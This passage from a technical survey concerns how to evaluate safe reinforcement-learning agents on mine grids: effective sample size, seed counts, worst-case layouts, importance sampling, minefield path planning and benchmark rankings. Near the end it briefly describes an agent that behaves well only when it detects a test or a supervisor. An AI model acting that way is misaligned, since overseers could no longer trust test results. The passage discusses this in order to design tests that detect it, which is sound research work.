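Running the agent 100 times on each of 50 layouts produces 5,000 results, but not 5,000 independent ones. If the agent misreads a layout, it may hit the same mine in most of its runs there. The average of *m* results with a pairwise correlation of ρ has (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m* times the variance of a single result, a formula that He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, prove for a different purpose, the choice of training examples. With *L* layouts and a correlation of 0.5 within each one, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average is

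$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Lm}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{50 \times 100}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 99 .$$

Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes on each of 50 layouts, and the correlation between outcomes on the same layout is 0.5. The first two episodes per layout are equivalent to 67 independent trials in total, and the other 98 add the equivalent of only 32 more. Even with unlimited episodes, the total can't exceed *L*/ρ, or 100, where *L* is the number of layouts and ρ is the correlation. A correlation close to 0.5 arises, for example, if the agent never hits a mine on nine layouts out of ten and hits one in half of its episodes on the tenth.

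Putting 99 into the formula for a clean record and claiming a risk below 3% would be a mistake, because results in which the agent never hits a mine contain no information about ρ. The bound that holds for any correlation counts each layout once, so it stays at 5.8% however many clean episodes the tester adds on the same layouts. Similarly, Kurečka and colleagues' significance test for Threshold UCT uses 300 runs per map and setting, but even a pass on all 64 large maps would be consistent with failure on up to 4.6% of new ones.

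When generating new layouts takes negligible computation, running one episode on each gives the most precise estimate of average risk. Repeated episodes on the same layout still help identify which layouts are dangerous. If the mines and slip probabilities are known and the policy depends only on the agent's cell, a tester can calculate the exact risk on each layout by solving a set of linear equations instead of running repeated episodes.

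### When the claim is about a method

All of this concerns one trained agent. Retraining with the same method but a different seed (the number that starts the random number generator) can produce a safer or more dangerous agent. The claim determines what the experimenter has to vary.

| Claim | What to vary |
|---|---|
| This agent is safe on this layout | Episodes |
| This agent is safe on layouts from this generator | Layouts |
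| This method produces safe agents | Training seeds, with many layouts for each agent |

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, applies the same rule by not counting its 200 test questions as 200 independent training seeds.

Results from a few seeds can be badly misleading when each run either succeeds or fails outright. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), one learning program averaged −178.6 over three seeds on a standard control task, where −200 means failure. Over ten seeds it averaged −144.9 and solved the task eight times. If its true success rate is 80%, three seeds will include two or more failures about one time in ten.

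Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect by training every method with 20 seeds. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with all 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, and a reader could not have detected this from the three-seed result alone.

Comparing two methods takes more seeds still. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, detecting a difference Δ takes about

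$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds per method, where the *z* values come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates α and β that the experimenter accepts. At the spread of 0.05 measured in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a five-point difference takes 16 seeds per method, a three-point difference 44 and a two-point difference about 99.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the reliability of confidence intervals. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks to establish the true scores, then checked how often intervals from small samples contained them. They concluded that reliable intervals take at least 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and task, whereas highly cited papers often use one, three or five. Because that much computation is often impractical, they want researchers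 to rely less on rankings and more on controlled experiments about how an algorithm works. Training on a small mine grid can take little computation, so there is less reason to use so few seeds there.

Some statistics that make rankings steadier can hide harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs. If one agent in ten hits mines on every layout, this average excludes it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests tolerance intervals for readers who care about individual agents, since a confidence interval only describes uncertainty about the mean. The arithmetic used for layouts also applies to seeds. If 29 seeds out of 29 produce an agent that meets its limit, then with 95% confidence at least 90% of agents trained this way would meet it.

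### The worst layouts

Suppose an agent never hits a mine on 95 of 100 layouts but hits one in 95% of its runs on the other five. Its average risk is 4.75%, well within a 10% limit. An owner who sends the vehicle across many different fields may accept that average, but an owner whose field resembles one of the five will almost certainly lose it.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) give a good procedure for reporting how an agent performs on its worst levels. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the α% on which it performs worst. They then run the agent again on those levels and report only the new results.

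A second set of runs on the worst layouts matters because the first set overstates their hit rate. If an agent has a 20% chance of hitting a mine on every layout, then after ten runs on each of 10,000 layouts, the worst 1% of layouts would show a hit rate of about 57% by luck alone. A new set of runs on those layouts would bring the figure back to about 20%.

On a simulated robot navigation task, the training methods that Rutherford and colleagues compared had similar success rates across all levels, but their own method did better on the worst levels. For each pair of methods, they also plot the number of levels at each combination of the two methods' success rates. This shows whether one method is better on nearly every level or the two fail on different levels.

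They measure success, which counts timeouts and mine hits alike as failures, so a mine-grid version should select layouts by hits instead. Along with the average, an experimenter could report the share of layouts that exceed the risk limit and the results of repeat runs on the worst 1% and 5% of layouts, and publish the layouts themselves.

A random sample can still miss the worst layouts the generator could produce. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for such layouts by altering the structure of mazes. They found surprisingly simple mazes in which agents with human-level average performance failed to reach the goal. Some of these failures carried over to agents with quite different networks, so layouts that defeat one agent are worth trying on others.

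### Harm during training

Papers differ in which episodes they use to calculate a "violation rate" and in what they count as a violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines it as the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) defines it as the share of evaluation episodes (100 by default) with any violation. An agent that hits exactly one mine per episode under a limit of two would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Di Castro and colleagues' 2019 rate counts only breaches of a limit on deviation risk, not mine hits.

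Harm during training matters when an agent learns on real equipment. Like Koprulu and colleagues, Tomilin and colleagues add up the average cost above the cost limit throughout training. On a task where a humanoid robot has to obey a speed limit, three of the four methods they measured this way exceeded the cost limit while learning, although all four met it at the end. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself.

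*CSPO* (2026) measures how many training epochs a method takes to get back within its limit after breaking it. It calculates the frequency of violations only after the first 30% of training, which excludes the stage when an agent has learned least.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, look at how long harm lasts within an episode. Their measure is the expected maximum of consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode τ, they find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, *d*_τ, and divide it by the episode's length, *l*_τ. They take the highest value in each batch *D* of episodes and average over batches:

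$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big] .$$

Eckel and colleagues calculate this separately for each third of training and, in their experiments, average only the worst 10% of batches. In their illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but one spends eight steps in a row inside a forbidden zone and the other never more than three. In 50-step episodes, the paths would score 0.16 (8/50) and 0.06 (3/50). They consider the long stay more harmful, and also less informative because an agent learns more about where the danger begins by moving along its edge.

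Their results also show why EMCC should be reported with the total cost. On one level of their test, with a cost limit of 5, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC of five methods in the last third of training, at 0.18. But it went straight through the forbidden zone, and its final policy had an average cost of 9. Nine steps out of 50 is exactly 0.18, so its score apparently reflects a short crossing that it made every time. The results average only three seeds, and some vary widely between seeds.

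EMCC works poorly for fatal mines. The longest possible run of hits is then one, so a fatal hit on the second move scores 0.5 and one on the fortieth scores 0.025.

### Looking for failures on purpose

For very small risks, random testing becomes impractical even in a simulator. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so they would have needed more episodes than they used for training to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. When they compared 50 versions of an agent by random testing, 36 never fell, which left no way to rank those 36.

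Their solution is to test more often where failure is likely and then correct for having done so. If the generator produces layout *X* with probability *p*(*X*) and the tester picks it with probability *q*(*X*), the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(X_i)}{q(X_i)}\,C_i ,$$

where *C_i* is 1 if the agent fails in test *i* and 0 otherwise. This is called importance sampling.

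Suppose 1% of layouts have a narrow gap between mines, and the agent fails on 20% of those and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is 0.2%, so 1,000 random tests would find about two failures. If the tester uses half of the 1,000 tests on layouts with narrow gaps, about 100 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%, which is correct. The standard error is about one-seventh that of random testing.

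The tester has to know which conditions are likely to cause failures. Uesato and colleagues train a network to predict failures, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. With this network, estimating the failure rate on the humanoid task to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of about 510,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adjusts how the random disturbances are sampled at each step, instead of the starting conditions. On a mine grid, that would mean making the agent slip more often beside mines.

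The estimate is correct on average as long as the tester gives every failure some chance of appearing, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the agent in the example also fails on one in 500 of the layouts without a narrow gap, which doubles its true failure rate to about 0.4%. The 500 tests on those layouts have a 37% chance of missing this second weakness, which would leave the estimate near 0.2%. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows the same problem in an example with three separate failure regions, where samplers that miss the third produce a biased estimate.

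Uneven weights also make each test less informative. He et al. ran 50 directed trials on a real robot, but by a standard formula their effective sample size was only about 12. Uesato et al. suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones and using the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures. In the worst case, this takes twice as many tests as random testing alone.

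## How closely does a grid of mines resemble real safety-critical planning?

Even a perfect estimate of how often an agent hits mines applies only to the simulated grid. The nearest real task is getting a vehicle across a possible minefield using a survey map. Researchers have studied that task separately, and its rules differ from those of the grids.

### Crossing a field of possible mines

*Random disambiguation paths for traversing a mapped hazard field* (Priebe, Fishkind and colleagues, 2005) starts from a map of detections, each with a probability of being a real hazard. When the traveller is close to a detection, they can check whether it is real, but checking incurs a penalty. The route depends on the results of these checks, so a plan is a binary tree. At each node, the traveller goes to a detection, checks it, and takes one branch if it is harmless and the other if it is a mine.

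Aksakallı and Ceyhan (2012), in *Optimal obstacle placement with disambiguations*, model the problem on a 100 × 100 lattice with moves to all eight neighbours. Each detection is a disc with a radius of 4.5 units, which the vehicle may enter only after a check shows it is harmless. Each check adds 5 units to the trip's length and is always correct.

With 39 detections, each of which may be unchecked, harmless or a confirmed mine, the vehicle can be in about 4 × 10¹⁸ states of knowledge at any one position. Planners therefore use approximations. A common one, reset disambiguation, treats each unchecked detection as extra distance. If a check costs *c* and the detection is a mine with probability ρ, then passing through it adds

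$$\frac{c}{1-\rho}$$

to the length of a route. That is the average cost of checking one such detection after another until one turns out to be harmless. With *c* = 5, a detection with ρ = 0.25 adds 6.7 units and one with ρ = 0.9 adds 50. The planner finds the shortest route with these additions, follows it to the first unchecked disc, checks it, updates the map and plans again.

In a small example with three discs, the target is 13 units away. The vehicle checks the middle disc, which is a mine, then the left disc, which is harmless, and passes through it. The trip totals 29.49 units, including 10 for the two checks.

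Much of this literature uses a real US Navy data set called COBRA, which contains 39 detections, 12 of mines and 27 of clutter. Aksakallı and Ceyhan rescaled it to fit their lattice. The start and target are 99 units apart, and avoiding the mines made the vehicle's trip about 13% longer, at 111.46 units with one check. A single crossing of one field is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

Under these rules the vehicle never hits a mine. Danger only causes delay, so there is no risk limit to satisfy. The grids discussed so far are harsher in this respect than the problem they resemble.

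The risk returns if checks can miss mines. If a check misses 2% of mines, a detection with ρ = 0.25 that passes its check still has a 0.7% chance of being a mine, so a vehicle with a risk limit of 1% could go through one such disc but not two.

The other change is to make the map incomplete. Suppose the survey found only 90% of the mines, so the 12 on the map imply that about 1.3 are missing. The detected mines lie in an 80 × 80 part of the field, and about 11% of that area is within 4.5 units of a straight route across it. If the missing mines could be anywhere in that area, the vehicle has roughly a 14% chance of meeting one on a route to which the planner assigns zero risk.

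Zhou and Ceyhan (2025), in *Solving the Constrained Random Disambiguation Path Problem via Lagrangian Relaxation*, do add a budget, but it limits the total resources used for checks, as when a vehicle can make only a limited number of scans. They solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, much like the planners that penalize risk.

One of the rules tested penalizes each detection by −α log(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that the detection is a real hazard. If detections are independent, the penalties along a route add up to −α times the logarithm of the probability that every detection on it is harmless. The weight α therefore determines how long a detour the planner will take to reduce risk. At α = 15, it will travel up to 10.4 extra units to avoid halving its chance of a clear route, and at α = 30, up to twice that distance.

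### Where real mines lie

Most mine-grid generators place each mine independently of the others. Armies more often lay mines in rows or belts to protect a position or close a route. When the original records are missing, clearance teams may have to reconstruct the pattern from accident reports, terrain and the positions of roads.

Aksakallı and Ceyhan measured how much the pattern of mines in a field affects the length of a trip across it. In their problem, one side places mines among clutter without knowing exactly where the clutter is, and the other side has to cross the field. They compared mines scattered over the whole field with mines scattered inside strips shaped like a line, a V or a W. The table shows the trip length for each pattern on the COBRA clutter, averaged over 100 random placements.

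| Mines | Scattered over the whole field | Most obstructive strip |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112.1 | 114.6 (line) |
| 20 | 113.0 | 129.5 (line) |
| 30 | 116.1 | 163.0 (line) |
| 40 | 123.5 | 168.9 (line) |
| 50 | 126.1 | 177.0 (V) |
| 60 | 127.7 | 171.9 (V) |

With 50 mines, scattering them adds 27 units to the direct distance, and arranging them in a V adds 78. The vehicle tends to drive into the V and get trapped in its elbow. A designer who places mines independently can therefore greatly underestimate how much a deliberate minefield of the same density obstructs a vehicle. The drop at 60 mines may occur because the vehicle avoids a crowded strip altogether, but Aksakallı and Ceyhan point out that the weaknesses of their planner could also explain it.

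With 12 mines, the pattern hardly matters. The Navy's actual layout delayed the vehicle slightly less than the average for each artificial pattern, so independent placement was a fair substitute for estimating trip length on this one sparse field.

*Adversarial Obstacle Placement with Spatial Point Processes for Optimal Path Disruption* (2025) treats obstacle placement as an optimisation problem in which the placer tries to maximise the cost of the traveller's lowest-cost route.

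The pattern of mines also affects what the agent can learn from a check. A confirmed mine makes its close neighbours less likely to be mines if whoever laid the mines spaced them out to avoid waste, but more likely if the mines lie in clusters. An agent that assumes the wrong pattern will update its belief in the wrong direction. Aksakallı and Ceyhan scattered the mines independently within each strip partly because their planner couldn't use such clues.

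The planner in Zhou and Ceyhan's *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (2025) assumes that nearby detections have similar probabilities of being mines, and that this similarity fades with distance. Each reading therefore also changes the estimates for detections that the sensor hasn't reached. In the simulated fields, detections near the goal are more likely to be real. Isolated detections are also more likely to be real, because the defender uses clusters of decoys to draw attention away from them.

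In an example with 40 detections, a simple penalty-based planner needed 120.43 units when it treated the detections as independent and 90.36, or 25% less, when it took their correlation into account. Zhou and Ceyhan's own planner, which also values information for its later use, needed 46.21. The example is a single field chosen to illustrate the method, so gains of this size may not be typical. The better routes also take much more computation. On fields with 40 detections, the most elaborate version of their planner averaged 209 seconds per crossing, compared with 0.2 seconds for the penalty-based planner.

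### What the grid keeps and what it leaves out

Mine grids have three features in common with real safety-critical planning. When a hit ends the episode, the agent can't undo it. The agent must keep harm within a set limit, even if exceeding it would earn more reward. And it often has to choose between a short, dangerous route and a longer, safer one.

Most mine grids leave out at least six other features of real safety-critical planning. The table gives a real example of each and a way to add it to the grid.

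| Missing feature | Real case | How a grid could include it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous motion | A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres after its brakes take hold, so a crash can be unavoidable well before contact. | Make speed and heading part of the state. |
| Delayed harm | An insulin dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar hours later. | Let a mine explode several moves after the agent triggers it. |
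| Correlated hazards | The false alarms in the COBRA data are concentrated around a diagonal line. | Draw mines and false alarms in rows or clusters. |
| Sensor faults | In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, false readings from one sensor made the flight software push the nose down repeatedly. | Freeze the detector at one reading for the rest of the episode. |
| Hazards nobody listed | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. | Add a kind of dangerous cell that never appeared in training. |
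| A disputed risk limit | An earlier United Nations standard for mine clearance asked for 99.6% of mines. Current international standards ask for all of them, down to a set depth. | Report results for a range of limits. |

These omissions don't all make a grid result too optimistic. Suppose a vehicle's route passes five mines, and the vehicle hits any mine its detector misses. If the detector misses each mine independently with probability 0.02, the vehicle hits at least one mine in 9.6% of crossings. If the detector instead fails completely in 2% of crossings and otherwise works perfectly, the miss rate per mine is the same, but the vehicle hits mines in only 2% of crossings. However, a complete failure also makes precautions such as a second scan useless.

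Delayed harm is a more consistent problem, because it causes methods that look only one move ahead to fail. It may also be why Kenton and colleagues' ensemble, which worked on lava grids, hardly helped in CoinRun.

### When the planner's simulator is wrong

A planner on a grid usually has an exact simulator of the world it will act in. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) instead tests a planner with an inaccurate simulator. The agent has to cross an 8 × 8 grid from the bottom left to the top right without entering any unsafe square. In eight squares at the top, wind pushes the agent down one square with probability 0.3, but the planning simulator has no wind.

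C-MCTS is a tree search that gets its cost estimates from a separate set of neural networks, called a safety critic. The critic trains in advance on a slower and more accurate simulator. During planning, the search cuts off any branch where the cost so far plus the critic's prediction exceeds the limit. If the networks' predictions for a move differ too much, the search does not use them and leaves the branch open.

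The comparison planner was CC-MCP, a version of CC-POMCP for agents that can see the full state. It sometimes took the route along the top of the grid, which would be optimal without wind, and the wind blew it into unsafe squares. C-MCTS kept to the two right-hand columns and had no violations in 100 episodes. C-MCTS used 512 simulations per plan and CC-MCP used about a million, so more search didn't make up for an inaccurate simulator.

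The result reflects the information available to the two methods more than how they search. C-MCTS had a critic trained with wind, while CC-MCP had no way to detect it. Errors in the better simulator, which put the chance of a push at 0.25 instead of 0.3, also matter little in this test, because with a cost limit of zero the planner only has to account for the presence of some wind beside the unsafe squares. With a limit of 0.1, for example, an error of that size could determine whether a route is acceptable.

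Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested errors in a sensor model. They used RockSample, in which a rover collects valuable rocks and has a limited budget for measuring their quality from a distance. When the training simulator overstated the sensor's accuracy by up to 32.5%, the rover relied on the sensor too much and kept to its budget less well than when the error was at most 11.7%.

An agent can also be wrong about where it is. *When to Localize?*, by Shek, Torshizi and colleagues, studies a robot that knows the map but drifts off course. An underwater robot, for example, may have to surface to find its position, which interrupts its work. At each step the robot either moves or checks its position, and it should check as few times as possible while keeping its probability of failure below a limit.

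On the 32 × 32 grids, the robot moves in the direction it is facing 80% of the time and drifts to one side otherwise. If it measures its position after every three moves, it will have drifted at least once between measurements about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49).

The group had earlier used CC-POMCP for this task. It needed more than 20 minutes of computing for a route with 55 waypoints, and it no longer reached the goal when they increased the motion noise. A planner can keep to its limit on grids where the agent always knows its own cell but be of little use when the agent has to work out its position.

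The new method, RiskRL, trains a network in advance. It represents the robot's belief as 100 possible positions and gives the network only two numbers: the share of those positions that are in collision and the distance to the goal. Neither number is tied to a particular map, which probably helps the policy carry over to new ones. On the training map, RiskRL succeeded in 93% of runs. A simple rule of taking a position fix after every three moves did equally well with fewer fixes. On a more complex new map, RiskRL's success rate was 13% higher than that rule's, with about as many fixes.

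These results don't test a strict limit, because the allowed probability of failure was 40%. An agent that failed 7% of the time was taking far more fixes than the limit required. The paper also reports that raising the threshold made the robot more cautious. A higher allowed failure rate should make it less cautious, so it is unclear what the threshold controlled.

### Richer simulated tasks

Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 extension of an OpenAI test set called Safety Gym, uses simulated physics instead of grid cells. A robot moves continuously through an arena, senses hazards with a simulated laser scanner, and receives rewards and costs as separate signals. In some tasks, the robot works from camera images.

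In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) argue that Safety-Gymnasium's camera tasks are closer to a grid than they look. They say that all of these tasks can be reduced to two dimensions because nothing moves vertically, and that the hazards either stand still or follow fixed paths.

HASARD has six tasks built on the *Doom* video game engine, each with three levels of difficulty. The agent sees only a first-person image of 160 × 120 pixels. In Volcanic Venture, the task most like a mine grid, the agent jumps between platforms to collect items and incurs a cost for standing on lava. At the second level the platforms change position at intervals, and at the third they also sway. In another task, the agent tries to collect weapons without exceeding its carrying capacity, and the hardest level adds worthless decoys, similar to the clutter in a minefield survey.

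Part of the difficulty is recognising the objects in the image. When the researchers gave each type of object its own fixed colour in the second level of the weapons task, the agent's reward rose by 21% at a similar cost. Most mine grids already give the agent this kind of labelling.

CRAX, a set of eight robot tasks that Tomilin and colleagues released in 2026, has safety costs that a grid can't easily express. In one task, the cost rises the further a walking robot's foot lands inside a hazard zone. In another, the robot has to walk while keeping certain legs off the ground. CRAX also reduces the grid's advantage in computing time, because it runs on graphics processors and simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. The full set of experiments took two weeks, compared with an estimated time of nearly a year.

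On five of the eight CRAX tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from camera images, not even standard PPO, which ignores costs.

### Do the same methods win?

Five constrained versions of PPO appear in both HASARD and CRAX. PPO-Lag adjusts the weight of a penalty on cost, and PPO-PID adjusts the same weight using the size, accumulated total and trend of the cost above the limit. PPO-Cost subtracts the cost from the reward, PPO-Sauté shows the agent how much more cost it can incur before reaching the limit, and P3O adds a penalty when the agent exceeds the limit.

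In the table, a method wins if it earns the highest reward among those whose average cost is within the limit. The HASARD figures come from applying this rule to HASARD's published averages.

| Method | HASARD wins (of 18) | HASARD, within limit | CRAX wins (of 24) | CRAX, within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-PID | 8 | 50% | 1 | 79% |
| P3O | 4 | 56% | 8 | 71% |
| PPO-Cost | 2 | 61% | 1 | 50% |
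| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 39% | 1 | 25% |
| PPO-Lag | 0 | 17% | 2 | 96% |

PPO-PID is the clear winner on HASARD but wins only once on CRAX. The strict rule doesn't cause this drop, and it understates PPO-PID's lead on HASARD, where the method's cost never exceeded the limit by more than 5%. If every method is allowed to exceed the limit by that much, PPO-PID wins 14 of the 18 cases. PPO-Lag's low compliance on HASARD does depend on the strict rule, because most of its violations were also small.

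Some of the disagreement may come from tuning. On one CRAX task, where a robot pushes a block, lowering a single PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been beating them. The setting controls how far the policy can change in one update and has nothing to do with safety.

If rankings change this much between two rich benchmarks with overlapping authors, we can't expect a ranking on a mine grid to hold elsewhere without testing it. The few direct comparisons have mixed results. Threshold UCT still earned more reward than CC-POMCP when Kurečka and colleagues moved from grids to Manhattan's streets, but Kenton and colleagues' ensemble lost most of its advantage in CoinRun.

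Simple tasks can still be useful for training. On HASARD's hardest item-collecting level, PPO-PID scored 18.82 points when it trained on the two easier levels first and 6.65 when it spent the same number of steps on the hardest level alone. Both agents stayed within the cost limit.

### What does failure on a simple grid show?

Leike and colleagues make the best-known case for simple tests. They suggest that grids can serve as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small grid is also unlikely to behave safely in a real setting, which is far more complicated and harder to test. Passing such a check doesn't imply that the algorithm is likely to behave safely there, since real settings contain difficulties that the grid lacks.

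Failing the grid test is strong evidence that a method is unsafe only if few safe methods fail it. Suppose half of all candidate methods would be unsafe in the real task, and 40% of those fail the test. If 2% of the safe methods also fail, a method that fails has a 95% chance of being unsafe. If 20% of the safe methods fail, that chance drops to 67%. Passing is weak evidence of safety in both cases, because a method that passes still has a 38% or 43% chance of being unsafe.

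A safe method can easily fail a grid test because of the grid's design. Mines may surround the start, or discounting may make the safe detour a bad plan, as on the sloping grid of Di Castro and colleagues. The lava test of Leike and colleagues has only one training layout, so a method can't learn from varied experience.

Other failures occur because the designer withheld part of the objective from the agent. In four of their eight problems, Leike and colleagues score the agent by a second function that it never sees, and they expect standard algorithms to fail because nothing in them addresses this hidden objective. They acknowledge that this can seem unfair, but argue that real designers often leave out part of what they want. Failure in these tests shows that an algorithm has no safeguard for such omissions. It doesn't show that the algorithm is bad at avoiding a specified danger, the ability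 that a mine grid with an explicit cost measures.

However simple or complex the grid, a pass can also mislead because a capable agent might learn to behave well only under test conditions. Leike and colleagues point to a similar case, diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran differently during them. One of their grids checks for this by telling the agent whether a supervisor is present and penalising a shortcut only when the supervisor is there.

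For a small grid with a known layout, the experimenter can check whether a failure is the method's fault by computing the best policy possible with the agent's information and putting it through the same test. If that policy also fails, either the limit was impossible to meet or the rewards conflicted with the safety test. If it passes, the experimenter can change one feature at a time, such as the discount factor, the number of training layouts or the accuracy of the simulator, and see which change lets the method pass. For example, if CC-MCP succeeds in the wind once its simulator includes the wind, that would suggest its earlier failure came from the inaccurate simulator rather than the planning method.
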